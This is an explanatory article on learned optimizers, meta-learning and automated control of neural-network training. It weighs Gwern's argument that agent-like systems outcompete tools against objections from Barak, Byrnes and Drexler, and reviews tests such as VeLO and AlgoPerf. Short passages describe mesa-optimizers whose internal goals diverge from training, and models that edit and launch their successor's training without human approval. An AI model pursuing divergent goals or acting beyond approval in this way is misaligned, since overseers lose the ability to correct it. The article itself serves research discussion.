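# Learned optimizers, meta-learning and architecture search: the evidence on systems that control their own training

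## How a training run works and which of its choices a system could make

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a body of data. A computer makes these adjustments, but people decide which formula changes the weights, how large each change is, what data the network sees and how many layers it has. Several lines of research hand some of these decisions to automated procedures. A learned optimizer is a small trained network that computes the weight changes for another network. Architecture search is an automated search over network designs. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the broader term for methods that improve a training procedure by training it. Language models can now also edit the code that trains other language models. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems with this kind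 of control will outcompete systems without it. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how much better the automated choices are than those of skilled people.

### One step of training

To train a language model, engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many positions, so lower is better. A loss of 3.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4 percent on the right token, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50 percent.

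The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, t is the step number, ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

A model with a single weight w illustrates how the learning rate affects a training step. The model predicts y as wx, its only data point is x = 2, y = 6, and the loss is the squared error. With w = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is 2(wx − y)x = −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, which brings the prediction to 3.6 and the loss down to 5.76. A learning rate of 0.125 moves w to exactly 3, where the loss is zero. A learning rate of 0.3 overshoots to w = 5.8 and raises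 the loss to 31.36. Simple algebra gives the best learning rate here, but nobody has such a formula for a real network, and engineers find a good value mostly by trial.

Computing the exact gradient would take a pass over the whole dataset at every step, so training programs estimate it from a small random sample, the batch, as Roitman explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, according to *Dion* (2025), a paper on distributed training. That makes about a million updates to the weights. Nobody could choose these updates one by one, so people choose the rule that produces them, which is called the optimizer.

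### AdamW and Muon

Plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to every weight, although gradients in different parts of a large network can differ greatly in size. Adam, an optimizer from 2014, deals with this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

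Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on. Adam corrects for that by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. AdamW, the variant that became the default for language models, then updates each weight as follows:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

The first fraction is the smoothed gradient divided by its typical size (ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so weights with gradients of 16 and 0.016 both move by almost exactly η. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero with strength λ.

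The W marks where the decay sits in the formula. Earlier software added the decay to the loss, so it was divided by √v̂ and weights with a history of large gradients shrank less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the division and reported a 15 percent relative improvement in test error on image-recognition tasks. They also found the learning rate and the decay strength easier to tune, because the best value of one depended much less on the other. Their formula multiplies the decay by a schedule factor instead of the learning rate. PyTorch, a widely used training library, multiplies it by the learning rate, as in the formula above and as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, PyTorch's version shrinks each weight by 0.01 percent per step, and the original,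 with its schedule factor at 1, shrinks it by 10 percent. An engineer who copies a decay setting from a paper into another program can therefore easily get it wrong.

AdamW treats every weight separately. Muon, the work of Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), treats a whole weight matrix W at once. In the notation of *NorMuon* (2025), with G for the matrix of gradients and μ for the momentum coefficient:

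$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t = \mathrm{orth}(M_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,O_t$$

The middle step, orthogonalization, is new. Any matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of each direction, called its singular value. Orthogonalization keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1, which gives O = UVᵀ.

Suppose the gradient of a 2×2 matrix has 5.05 in both diagonal places and 4.95 in the other two. Its singular values are 10 and 0.1. The larger belongs to a direction in which all four weights move together, and the smaller to one in which the diagonal weights move opposite to the other two. AdamW's first step moves all four weights by the same amount, so the weaker direction disappears. Muon's first O is the identity matrix, in which the two directions count equally. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes the method's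 purpose as learning in the rare directions too. The formula cannot distinguish useful signal from noise in a weak direction, but in tests such as those in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matches or beats AdamW.

Exact factorization of every matrix at every step would cost too much. Muon approximates it with a few rounds of a polynomial called the Newton–Schulz iteration:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

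PyTorch's *Muon* defaults to five rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315, which gives a rough result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that these tuned constants quickly bring the singular values to between 0.7 and 1.3. Muon handles only the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers, and AdamW still updates everything else, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors. A common variant rescales Muon's step to the typical size of an AdamW step, so that engineers can reuse the learning rate and decay they had already tuned. Muon also needs less memory because it keeps one running average per weight, while AdamW keeps two. Even so, *MeqMuon* (2026) observes that AdamW remains in wide use for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text.

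### The other choices

An optimizer still leaves open many hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent does not adjust. The most prominent is the learning rate, which engineers usually vary during a run according to a schedule. In its experiments, Essential AI raised the learning rate linearly during a warm-up and then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its maximum. Engineers must know the length of the run in advance to use a cosine schedule. Roitman describes a newer schedule that avoids this, with a warm-up over the first 1 to 5 percent of steps, a long constant stretch, and a fast decay over the last 10 to 20 percent. Engineers can start the decay whenever they decide to end the run.

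Batch size is another choice. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and lets more chips work in parallel, so the run finishes sooner. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the model needs more tokens to reach the same loss. Engineers sometimes change the batch size during a run too; the runs in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* ramp up to final batches of 50 or 75 million tokens.

The architecture is the network's design, including the number of layers, their width and the kind of computation each one does. Engineers usually choose it before the run, because most changes would mean starting again. They also choose which data sources to include, in what proportions and in what order, and these choices together are called a curriculum.

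To judge a training run, engineers track the validation loss, which is the model's loss on data kept out of training. The training loss can be misleading because a network may memorize examples it has seen many times. In large language-model runs, the gap between the two losses often hardly matters because the model sees most text only once. Essential AI used the training loss on each new batch in place of validation loss.

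Gwern sees no difference in principle between setting a learning-rate schedule and setting the number of layers, since both are hyperparameters. He thinks people tune a few hyperparameters by algorithm and set the rest by hand only because the full set seems too hard to search. The table describes each choice in turn.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What could make it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Researchers derive a formula such as AdamW or Muon | A small trained network, or a program that searches over formulas |
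| Learning rate, decay and schedules | Engineers, from trial runs and earlier recipes | A scaling rule (a formula that predicts good settings for a large model from small ones), a search algorithm, or a controller that reacts to the loss |
| Batch size | Engineers, with an eye to the number of chips | The same search algorithms and controllers |
| Data and its order | Data teams, who filter and mix sources | A learned curriculum, or a model that picks or writes examples |
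| Architecture | Researchers, by experience and small experiments | Architecture search |
| Training code, including kernels (low-level programs for heavy operations on a chip) | Engineers | A research agent, meaning a language model that edits code, runs experiments and decides what to try next |
| When to stop | Engineers, within a budget | A rule or controller that watches the validation loss |

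### Inner loop and outer loop

The automated procedures in the right-hand column usually find which choices work by training networks and comparing them. This creates two nested loops, an inner loop that trains a network and an outer loop that adjusts the training procedure.

The largest model in one set of Essential AI's experiments had 3.7 billion weights and took 100 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chips to process 160 billion tokens. That run is one pass through the inner loop. If an engineer wants to try eight values for each of two settings, the outer loop has 64 combinations to go through, each with a full training run, for a total of nearly 820,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model of 2024 took 2.788 million hours on a different chip, so this search on a far smaller model would use almost 30 percent as many hours. Engineers therefore tune on small models and carry the settings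 over to large ones.

Besides picking from a grid, the outer loop can train an update rule. A small network replaces the formula for AdamW, taking a weight's gradient and some of its history as inputs and outputting the change to that weight. The outer loop uses this network to train another network for a few thousand steps, records the loss, and adjusts the small network's own weights to lower the loss next time. It repeats this over many tasks. This process is called meta-training, and it produces a learned optimizer. The unroll is the stretch of inner-loop steps over which the outer loop judges the rule. An unroll of 2,000 steps covers 0.2% of a run as long as Llama 3's, so the rule may not work on longer runs. It may also fail to work on models and tasks unlike those used in meta-training, an ability called meta-generalization.

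The term "learned optimizer" is easily confused with a well-known idea in AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call gradient descent the "base optimizer". If the network it produces also runs such a search, for instance a planning algorithm, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its objective may differ from the loss that shaped it. They set aside meta-learned training rules as a different subject. In training research, a learned optimizer changes the weights of another network, and engineers can discard it when training ends, whereas a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that runs its own search, whatever rule produced its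 weights. Good results for learned optimizers therefore give no direct evidence about whether trained models pursue goals.

### Four levels of control

The procedures in the table differ in when they act and in what they can change. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

1. Offline search. Engineers, often with a search program, try options before the main run and then fix the winner. The 64-run grid belongs here, and so does most architecture search.
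2. A learned rule inside training. A learned optimizer computes the weight changes at every step of the run.
3. A controller during the run. It reads signals such as the loss or the size of the gradients and changes settings, for instance the learning rate or the mix of data, while training continues.
4. A model that edits its own training. A language model rewrites the code, or selects or writes the data, that will train it or its successor.

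Some cases are borderline. AdamW adapts its step for every weight, but people wrote the formula, so it is ordinary hand design. A formula that a search program found and engineers then froze counts as offline search, even though no person wrote it. Such a formula is closer to a learned optimizer than the labels suggest, since both turn a history of gradients into an update by a fixed calculation. But the learned optimizer has many parameters that nobody chose, and running a network for every weight takes extra computation at each step. The batch-size ramp in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* changes a setting during the run, but it is not a controller because it follows a plan made beforehand and does not respond to the run itself. A two-line rule that halves the learning rate whenever the validation loss stalls is a controller, even though nothing in it is learned.

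In self-directed training, which starts at the second level, a learned component or the model itself makes some of the choices while the work is under way. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at another. A team may gain a lot from a careful offline search but nothing from letting a trained controller make choices during the run.

### Tool AI and agent AI

How much a system controls is separate from whether a person approves what it does. The usual terms for describing approval, "tool" and "agent", come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom Gwern quotes. In Karnofsky's account, both calculate which action would best serve some measure, given their data. A tool then shows the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver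 can ignore.

The distinction between tools and agents is separate from the four levels. A language model that proposes a change to its successor's training code, which an engineer reads and accepts or rejects, is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, although it works at the fourth level. It would be an agent if it made the change and launched the run itself. Gwern extends the idea of an action well beyond route planning. He counts choosing which examples to train on next, choosing a step size, and concentrating computation on one part of an input, even though none of these affects anything outside the computer. By that definition, an ordinary image classifier with some control over its own data is already partly an agent. His argument about competition relies on this wider meaning.

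## The argument that systems gain from controlling their own training

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes two arguments. The first, a commercial one, is that a system slows down when a person must approve every action. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The second applies directly to training. Gwern argues that a system with control over its own data, settings and design will also become better at pure prediction, the work a tool AI specializes in.

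### From gradient steps to network design

Gwern sorts the possible actions by level, from a single computation through gradient steps and data selection to the design of the network. At the level of a single computation, a network can decide how long to work on an input. At the level of data, a system can ask for labels on the examples that would teach it the most. Beyond these levels, a system can act on an environment and learn from the result. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from records of human games and then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

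Gwern thinks control helps at all these levels for much the same reason: most data points give a learner little new information. Suppose a program must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where every number below it is labeled "no" and every number above it "yes". With randomly chosen examples, the program needs on the order of 1,000 labels to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose its examples, it can request the label of the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat, which takes only ten labels. Gwern cites a survey by Settles (2010) for the general result that, for an error of ε, the number of labels needed falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). A gain this large requires a very simple problem, with a single threshold and no wrong labels.

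Another of his examples supports his case less well. If customers each look at two random queues and join the shorter one, the longest expected wait is much shorter than if they each join one queue at random. Looking at three or more queues improves on this by only a constant factor. If training is similar, a simple rule with a little control could achieve most of the gain, and an elaborate controller would add little.

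Gwern admits that the extra control makes a system harder to build, can require much more computation, and uses some of the data to train the added flexibility. He expects the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks as datasets and computers grow, and he quotes François Chollet's January 2019 forecast that automated search would replace the hand-found tricks of deep learning within ten years.

### The superset step

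Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can do, and it can also act. Where actions do not help, it can stop acting and behave as a tool. Where they help, it does better. If Π stands for the set of policies (ways of behaving) open to each system and V for how well a policy performs, the claim is:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

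The inequality is correct, because adding options cannot lower a maximum. But it compares the best policy in each set, and a real system has to find its policy from limited experience. Gwern himself limits the argument to agents that have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses.

A small example shows what the conditions amount to. A controller can switch the learning rate in a run of n equal segments. The engineers' setting is already good, so the alternative has a one-in-five chance of being 5 percent more efficient and a four-in-five chance of being 5 percent less efficient. The controller needs four segments to find out which. Its expected gain, measured in segments, is

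$$0.2 \times 0.05\,n \;-\; 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 4 \;=\; 0.01\,n - 0.16$$

The controller's gain is negative for any run shorter than 16 segments. In a run of 100 segments, it gains 0.84 of a segment, which is less than 1 percent.

The proof also assumes, though Gwern does not say so, that the controller loses nothing by declining to act. A learned optimizer that copies AdamW exactly is slower than AdamW because it does extra computation. A single step that is far too large can also wreck the weights, and the controller cannot undo the damage by doing nothing afterwards. Engineers then have to go back to a saved copy and repeat the work.

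The proof assumes that nobody acts on the tool's behalf, which makes the tool too easy to beat. In real training runs, engineers already adjust the procedure between runs. An automated procedure therefore has to beat a tool together with its engineers, and the superset argument does not cover that comparison.

### Objections from Barak, Byrnes and Drexler

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, questions how much of a model's ability comes from acting. *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift*, his post from May 2023, compares a language model to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion strongwoman. In his view, a person or an AI agent can use the model's intelligence in the same way, for their own goals. In the discussion under the post, he estimates that 99.9 percent of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next token of fixed text, and he says nobody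 could take "3.6 Trillion gradient steps" by having a model act and wait for a reward. That figure makes sense only as a count of predicted tokens, since a training run the size of Llama 3's updates the weights only about a million times. His point still holds, because text provides a training signal at every token, while an action provides one only after something has carried it out and judged the result.

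Barak does not deny that agents are useful, and he expects people to build them on top of predictors. One commenter replied that predictors are very easy to turn into agents and that competition pushes people to do it. The two sides barely conflict on training, because a model can learn entirely from fixed text while a learned optimizer computes its updates and a controller picks its next batch. Barak's estimate strengthens the case for automating those choices. If 99.9 percent of the computation goes into pretraining, a 10 percent saving there would be about 100 times the computation used for everything else. The estimate is from 2023, and developers have since moved much more computation into reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions.

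In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes finds it plausible that outer loops will adjust settings, such as the number of layers, in a learning algorithm that people wrote. He doubts that an outer loop will invent the learning algorithm itself, leaving its makers with no idea how it works. He argues that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits well because it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like. A learning algorithm fits poorly because it can take weeks to run on a large cluster and depends on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent.

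Slow trials also yield little information. If each trial takes weeks or months, Byrnes estimates that the outer loop will collect only dozens of bits, enough to tune a few settings. For example, picking the best of 64 finished runs yields six bits (2⁶ = 64), but a learned optimizer may have thousands of weights to determine. Meta-training avoids this shortage by using small tasks that finish quickly, which makes meta-generalization more important.

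Byrnes's last reason is speed. A learning algorithm discovered inside a neural network has to run on the network's own operations, mostly matrix multiplication. It would sort a list far more slowly than ordinary code does, and Byrnes expects the whole algorithm to be slower by orders of magnitude. Learned optimizers have a milder version of this slowdown, but a search that produces a short formula avoids it, because engineers can program the formula normally. Simple principles make short formulas, so the simplicity that Byrnes counts against automated design could also make good rules easier to find. When he wrote, he knew of no meta-learning work that had designed a learning algorithm from scratch and reached state-of-the-art results.

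Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI will automate AI development but sees no need for an agent that improves itself. His report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute divides the work into loosely connected tasks, including devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching over architectures and designing chips. Specialized systems could do each task, since none requires competence in everything. Developers could also pool data from many copies of a system, build the improved version centrally and test it before release. Drexler thinks combining all this in one self-modifying agent would make the work harder without improving performance.

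Under Gwern's broad definition, many of Drexler's services would count as agents because they choose settings or data, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as an agent. The rest is an empirical question of whether a system gains from changing its training during a run or does just as well when a separate service improves the procedure between runs.

Language models have since weakened part of Drexler's case. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that his report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), as he calls his proposal, neglected foundation models, which developers train once and adapt to many tasks. In his retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that a single system can have broad abilities, which he says "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build. He still thinks language-model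 development fits his picture, and cites models that generate training data for other models. One general model could fill several of his service roles, so the division of labour no longer requires separate specialized systems.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a generally better training rule, whether a person or a machine designs it. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, for search and optimization, in 1997. They proved that any two search procedures that never test the same input twice perform equally well after the same number of tests, when performance is averaged with equal weight over every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values.

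Suppose three settings, A, B and C, can each be good or bad, which gives eight possible worlds. One procedure always tests A and then B. Another tests A, then tests B if A was good and C if A was bad. Over the eight worlds, each procedure finds two good settings in two worlds, one good setting in four worlds and none in two. Reacting to the first result gains nothing, because across these worlds whether A is good is unrelated to whether B or C is good.

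Training problems have more structure than most of the functions that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over. A small change in the weights usually changes the loss only a little, and a learning rate that works for one model often works for a slightly larger one. On functions without any such regularity, AdamW does no better than guessing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a hand-designed rule to a learned one, but it does imply that a rule can beat another only by fitting its tasks better. AdamW's fit comes from years of trials by many people on many kinds of network. A learned optimizer gets its fit from its meta-training tasks, and it has no guarantee of performing well outside them.

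### The two-level objective

Meta-training has a two-level objective. Let φ be the weights of a learned optimizer u, τ a training task, and θ the weights of the network that u trains for T steps. The outer loop minimizes the average final loss over the tasks:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - u_\phi\big(\nabla L_\tau(\theta_t),\, s_t\big), \qquad \min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[L_\tau(\theta_T)\big]$$

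Here, s is the history that the optimizer keeps, such as AdamW's two running averages, and T is the length of the unroll. If φ is a single number η and u is η∇L, this reduces to the ordinary problem of choosing a learning rate.

Ideally T would be the length of a real run, but the outer loop needs many unrolls, and running them all at full length would take too much compute. Short unrolls favour rules that lower the loss quickly, even when those rules do worse later. Researchers call this short-horizon bias, and it appears even in a loss with two weights, ½(a² + 0.01b²). At the starting point a = 1 and b = 10, each weight contributes 0.5 to a total loss of 1. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 0.01η.

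| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.067 |
| 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.011 |

A learning rate of 1 removes *a*'s share of the loss immediately. A rate of 1.9 makes *a* alternate between positive and negative values, but it shrinks *b* almost twice as fast, and the long-run loss depends on *b*. An outer loop that chose between these rates with an unroll of nine steps or fewer would pick 1, the worse rate in the long run. In real training, gradient noise adds to this bias, because cutting the learning rate early damps the noise and lowers the loss at once, while the slower progress shows only later.

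Longer unrolls reduce the bias but make the outer loop's own gradients unreliable. To adjust φ by gradient descent, the outer loop must work out how each early step affected the final loss. A small change to the weights at step t passes through every later step. If the inner rule is plain gradient descent and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, the change grows or shrinks as follows:

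$$\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_t} = \prod_{k=t}^{T-1}\big(I - \eta H_k\big)$$

If each factor stretches some direction by 1 percent, an unroll of 2,000 steps multiplies the change by about 440 million. If each shrinks it by 1 percent, about two billionths of the change remains. In the toy loss, a learning rate of 2.01 produces the 1 percent stretch. A few exploding unrolls can dominate the average over all tasks.

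Evolution strategies avoid the long product. The outer loop makes random changes to φ, trains a network with each version, and moves φ toward the changes that led to lower final loss. But this takes many unrolls, and the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of weights in φ. Researchers can also cut an unroll into short pieces and update φ after each one, which saves computation but brings back some of the short-horizon bias.

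### When automation pays

Even a procedure that beats every rival may cost too much to find. Suppose a team plans N training runs, each costing C with the best hand-designed method. An automated procedure reaches the same validation loss for (1 − s)C, where s is the fraction saved, after a one-time cost D to find it. The team would spend NC by hand and D + N(1 − s)C with automation, so automation pays if

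$$N \times C \times s \;>\; D$$

The saving s has to be net of any overhead. A learned optimizer that needs 10 percent fewer steps but takes 5 percent longer per step saves 1 − 0.9 × 1.05, or 5.5 percent, of training time. If each step takes 12 percent longer, it saves nothing.

In an invented example, a training run costs $10 million with AdamW, $8.4 million with Muon and $8 million with a new automated procedure that cost $15 million to find. The team plans 20 runs. Muon is the right comparison because it is free to use. Against Muon, the procedure saves $0.4 million per run, or $8 million in all, so the team loses $7 million after paying for the search. Against AdamW, it saves $2 million per run, or $40 million in all, which makes the search look worthwhile. If every run cost twice as much, the saving over Muon would be $16 million and the search would just pay for itself, provided the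 procedure worked equally well at the larger scale without a new search.

N depends on who uses the procedure. A company that keeps its procedure secret can count only its own runs, while the cost of a procedure that anyone can download may be spread over thousands. D varies just as widely. For example, the learned optimizers VeLO and Celo2 had very different meta-training budgets. The rule also leaves out revenue. A company in a close race may accept a loss on training costs if the procedure gives it a better model sooner, and Gwern's competitive pressure would act in such cases.

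Theory cannot determine s, because a proof that a better rule exists does not guarantee that a search will find it, and the difficulty of a search is weak evidence of what a larger budget could achieve. A team can take N and C from its plans and estimate D from earlier searches, but to measure s it has to train the same model with the automated procedure and with a hand-designed one, tuning both with equal care.

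## Controlled tests of learned optimizers

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz et al., 2016) was an early comparison of learned and hand-designed optimizers. Its learned optimizer was an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at every step. On small problems, the LSTM reached a lower loss than Adam, according to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien et al., 2026). Later work has mostly tried to get the same result, using little compute, on networks much larger than the ones in meta-training.

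### From 39 features to one update

Most current learned optimizers are simpler than that LSTM. They apply one tiny network to each weight in the model separately, with the same parameters φ each time. In the baseline that Huang and colleagues use, this network takes in 39 numbers about a weight and returns two.

The 39 inputs include the weight's value, its gradient, a running average of the squared gradient and three running averages of the gradient, which look back over roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Others describe the row and column of the weight matrix in which the weight sits, and eleven encode how many steps the run has taken. The two outputs are a direction d and a size m, and the program combines them as follows:

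$$(d, m) = f_\phi(\text{features}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed at 0.001. If d is 1 and m is 0, the weight moves by 0.001. Raising m to 1,000 multiplies the move by 2.7, and lowering it to −1,000 divides it by 2.7. The exponential lets the network change its step by large factors, while the small constants keep steps small early in meta-training, when φ is still close to random.

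One of the inputs is the smoothed gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is almost exactly Adam's update. A network that copied this input into d and set m to zero would behave much like Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. So a learned optimizer's inputs are statistics that people designed over decades, and meta-training only finds a way to combine them.

### Evolution strategies in detail

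Evolution strategies adjust φ by trial runs, usually in pairs. The outer loop draws P random changes ε, each with typical size σ, and trains a network twice for each, once with φ + ε and once with φ − ε. It then estimates the gradient from the difference in loss:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i) - L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

Suppose φ is a single number, σ is 0.1 and the one random change is +0.1. If the two runs end at losses of 2.9 and 3.1, the estimate is 0.1 × (−0.2) / 0.02 = −1, so the outer loop raises φ.

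Cutting the unroll into segments, so that φ can be updated after each one, introduces an error. In an unroll of two segments, with a fresh random change to φ in each, the loss in the second segment depends on both changes, because the first change affected the weights that the second segment started from. An estimate that uses only the second change omits the first one's influence, which reintroduces short-horizon bias.

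Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein introduced in 2021, correct the error by multiplying each segment's loss difference by the sum of all the random changes so far:

$$\xi_k = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_k$$

The weights and the optimizer's running averages carry over from one segment to the next. With segments of 50 steps, an unroll of 2,000 steps yields 40 updates to φ instead of one. This adds noise, because after 40 segments the sum of the changes is typically about six times as large as any single change.

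The outer loop also needs a score for the whole unroll. VeLO's developers used the final loss. The later optimizers that needed less compute use the average loss over the unroll, which rewards early progress more.

### VeLO and its re-test

VeLO, the "versatile learned optimizer" that Metz and colleagues at Google released in 2022, was an attempt to solve meta-generalization by scaling up meta-training. An LSTM processes each weight matrix as a whole and produces the parameters of a small per-weight network like the one above. The team meta-trained VeLO on image classifiers, autoencoders, language models and other networks of many shapes, increasing the problem sizes and unroll lengths over time. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or 2.9 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek's 2024 model took to train.

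VeLO's developers wanted an optimizer that needs no tuning, so a user gives it only the planned number of training steps. They reported that it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of the 83 tasks in their own test suite, and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent of them. If speedups of that size held for other people's models, they could eventually save more compute than meta-training used.

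Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, using four tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms from the industry consortium MLCommons. The tasks were classifying ImageNet photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting properties of molecules. The hand-designed optimizers in the comparison were Adam, its relatives NAdam and NAdamW, and two kinds of gradient descent with momentum, all on default settings. For each task they set a target, roughly the best optimizer's result after 75 percent of the allowed time, and measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. A score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every task.

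| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Training score | Validation targets reached | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 1 of 4 | 0.24 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |

Untuned Adam beat VeLO on training loss, which VeLO was meta-trained to reduce, on every task. VeLO came first on validation results, which Rezk and colleagues attribute mostly to overfitting. VeLO takes longer per step (39 percent longer on the advertising task, though hardly any longer on two others), so it completes fewer steps in the same time, and stopping early helps on tasks where networks overfit. When they measured the training budget in steps instead of seconds, VeLO's validation score fell to 0.39, below Adam's 0.50, which gives this explanation some support.

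VeLO's validation lead also looks better than it is because its rivals were untuned. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9 percent accuracy in the allowed time and NAdamW reached 71.4 percent, but a run with tuned hyperparameters reached 77.5 percent, a gain over NAdamW several times as large as VeLO's.

Rezk and colleagues also disputed that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depend on the number of steps the user specifies. When they specified only 75 percent of the steps that would fit in the time limit, VeLO reached the advertising training target, which it had missed with the full number, but then missed the molecule target. This objection is weaker than the others because cosine schedules also need the length of the run, and the hand-designed rivals that used them got it from a step estimate.

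The test covered only four tasks and no language model, so it cannot rule out that VeLO does well only on networks close to those it was meta-trained on. More seriously, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) later found in *Celo2* that VeLO did not generalize to models with more than about 600 million weights. It therefore could not have repaid its cost on large language models, where most of the money is spent.

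### The AlgoPerf competition

MLCommons later opened its benchmark to outside entries. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. Ten teams submitted 18 training algorithms. Each algorithm had to train eight networks to a fixed validation target as fast as possible on the same eight GPUs. Six altered versions of the tasks served to catch algorithms that worked only on the published ones. Entries could set the update rule, schedule, batch size and order of the data, but could not change the network.

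There were two rulesets. Under external tuning, each algorithm came with its own range of hyperparameters, and the organizers tried five settings from it and counted only the fastest. Under self-tuning, any hyperparameter search counted toward the time limit, which was three times as long. The self-tuning rules suit a learned optimizer well, since VeLO's main promise was that it needed no tuning.

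The score rewards reliability as much as speed. An entry earns (4 − r)/3 points on a task, where r is its time divided by the fastest entry's time. It earns nothing if it misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest entry. The final score is the average over the eight tasks, so an entry that is the fastest on every task scores 1, and one that always takes 2.5 times as long as the fastest scores 0.5.

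| Self-tuning entry | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | Hand-designed | 0.85 |
| Baseline (NAdamW) | Hand-designed | 0.82 |
| NAdamW, three settings in sequence | Hand-designed | 0.33 |
| Sinv6 75 | Learned | 0.14 |
| Sinv6 | Learned | 0.09 |
| AdamG | Hand-designed | 0.00 |

Schedule-Free AdamW averages earlier weights instead of decaying the learning rate, so it needs no planned schedule. It trained about 8 percent faster than the baseline. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, training about 28 percent faster than its baseline. It is a hand-designed method that, like Muon, treats a weight matrix as a whole.

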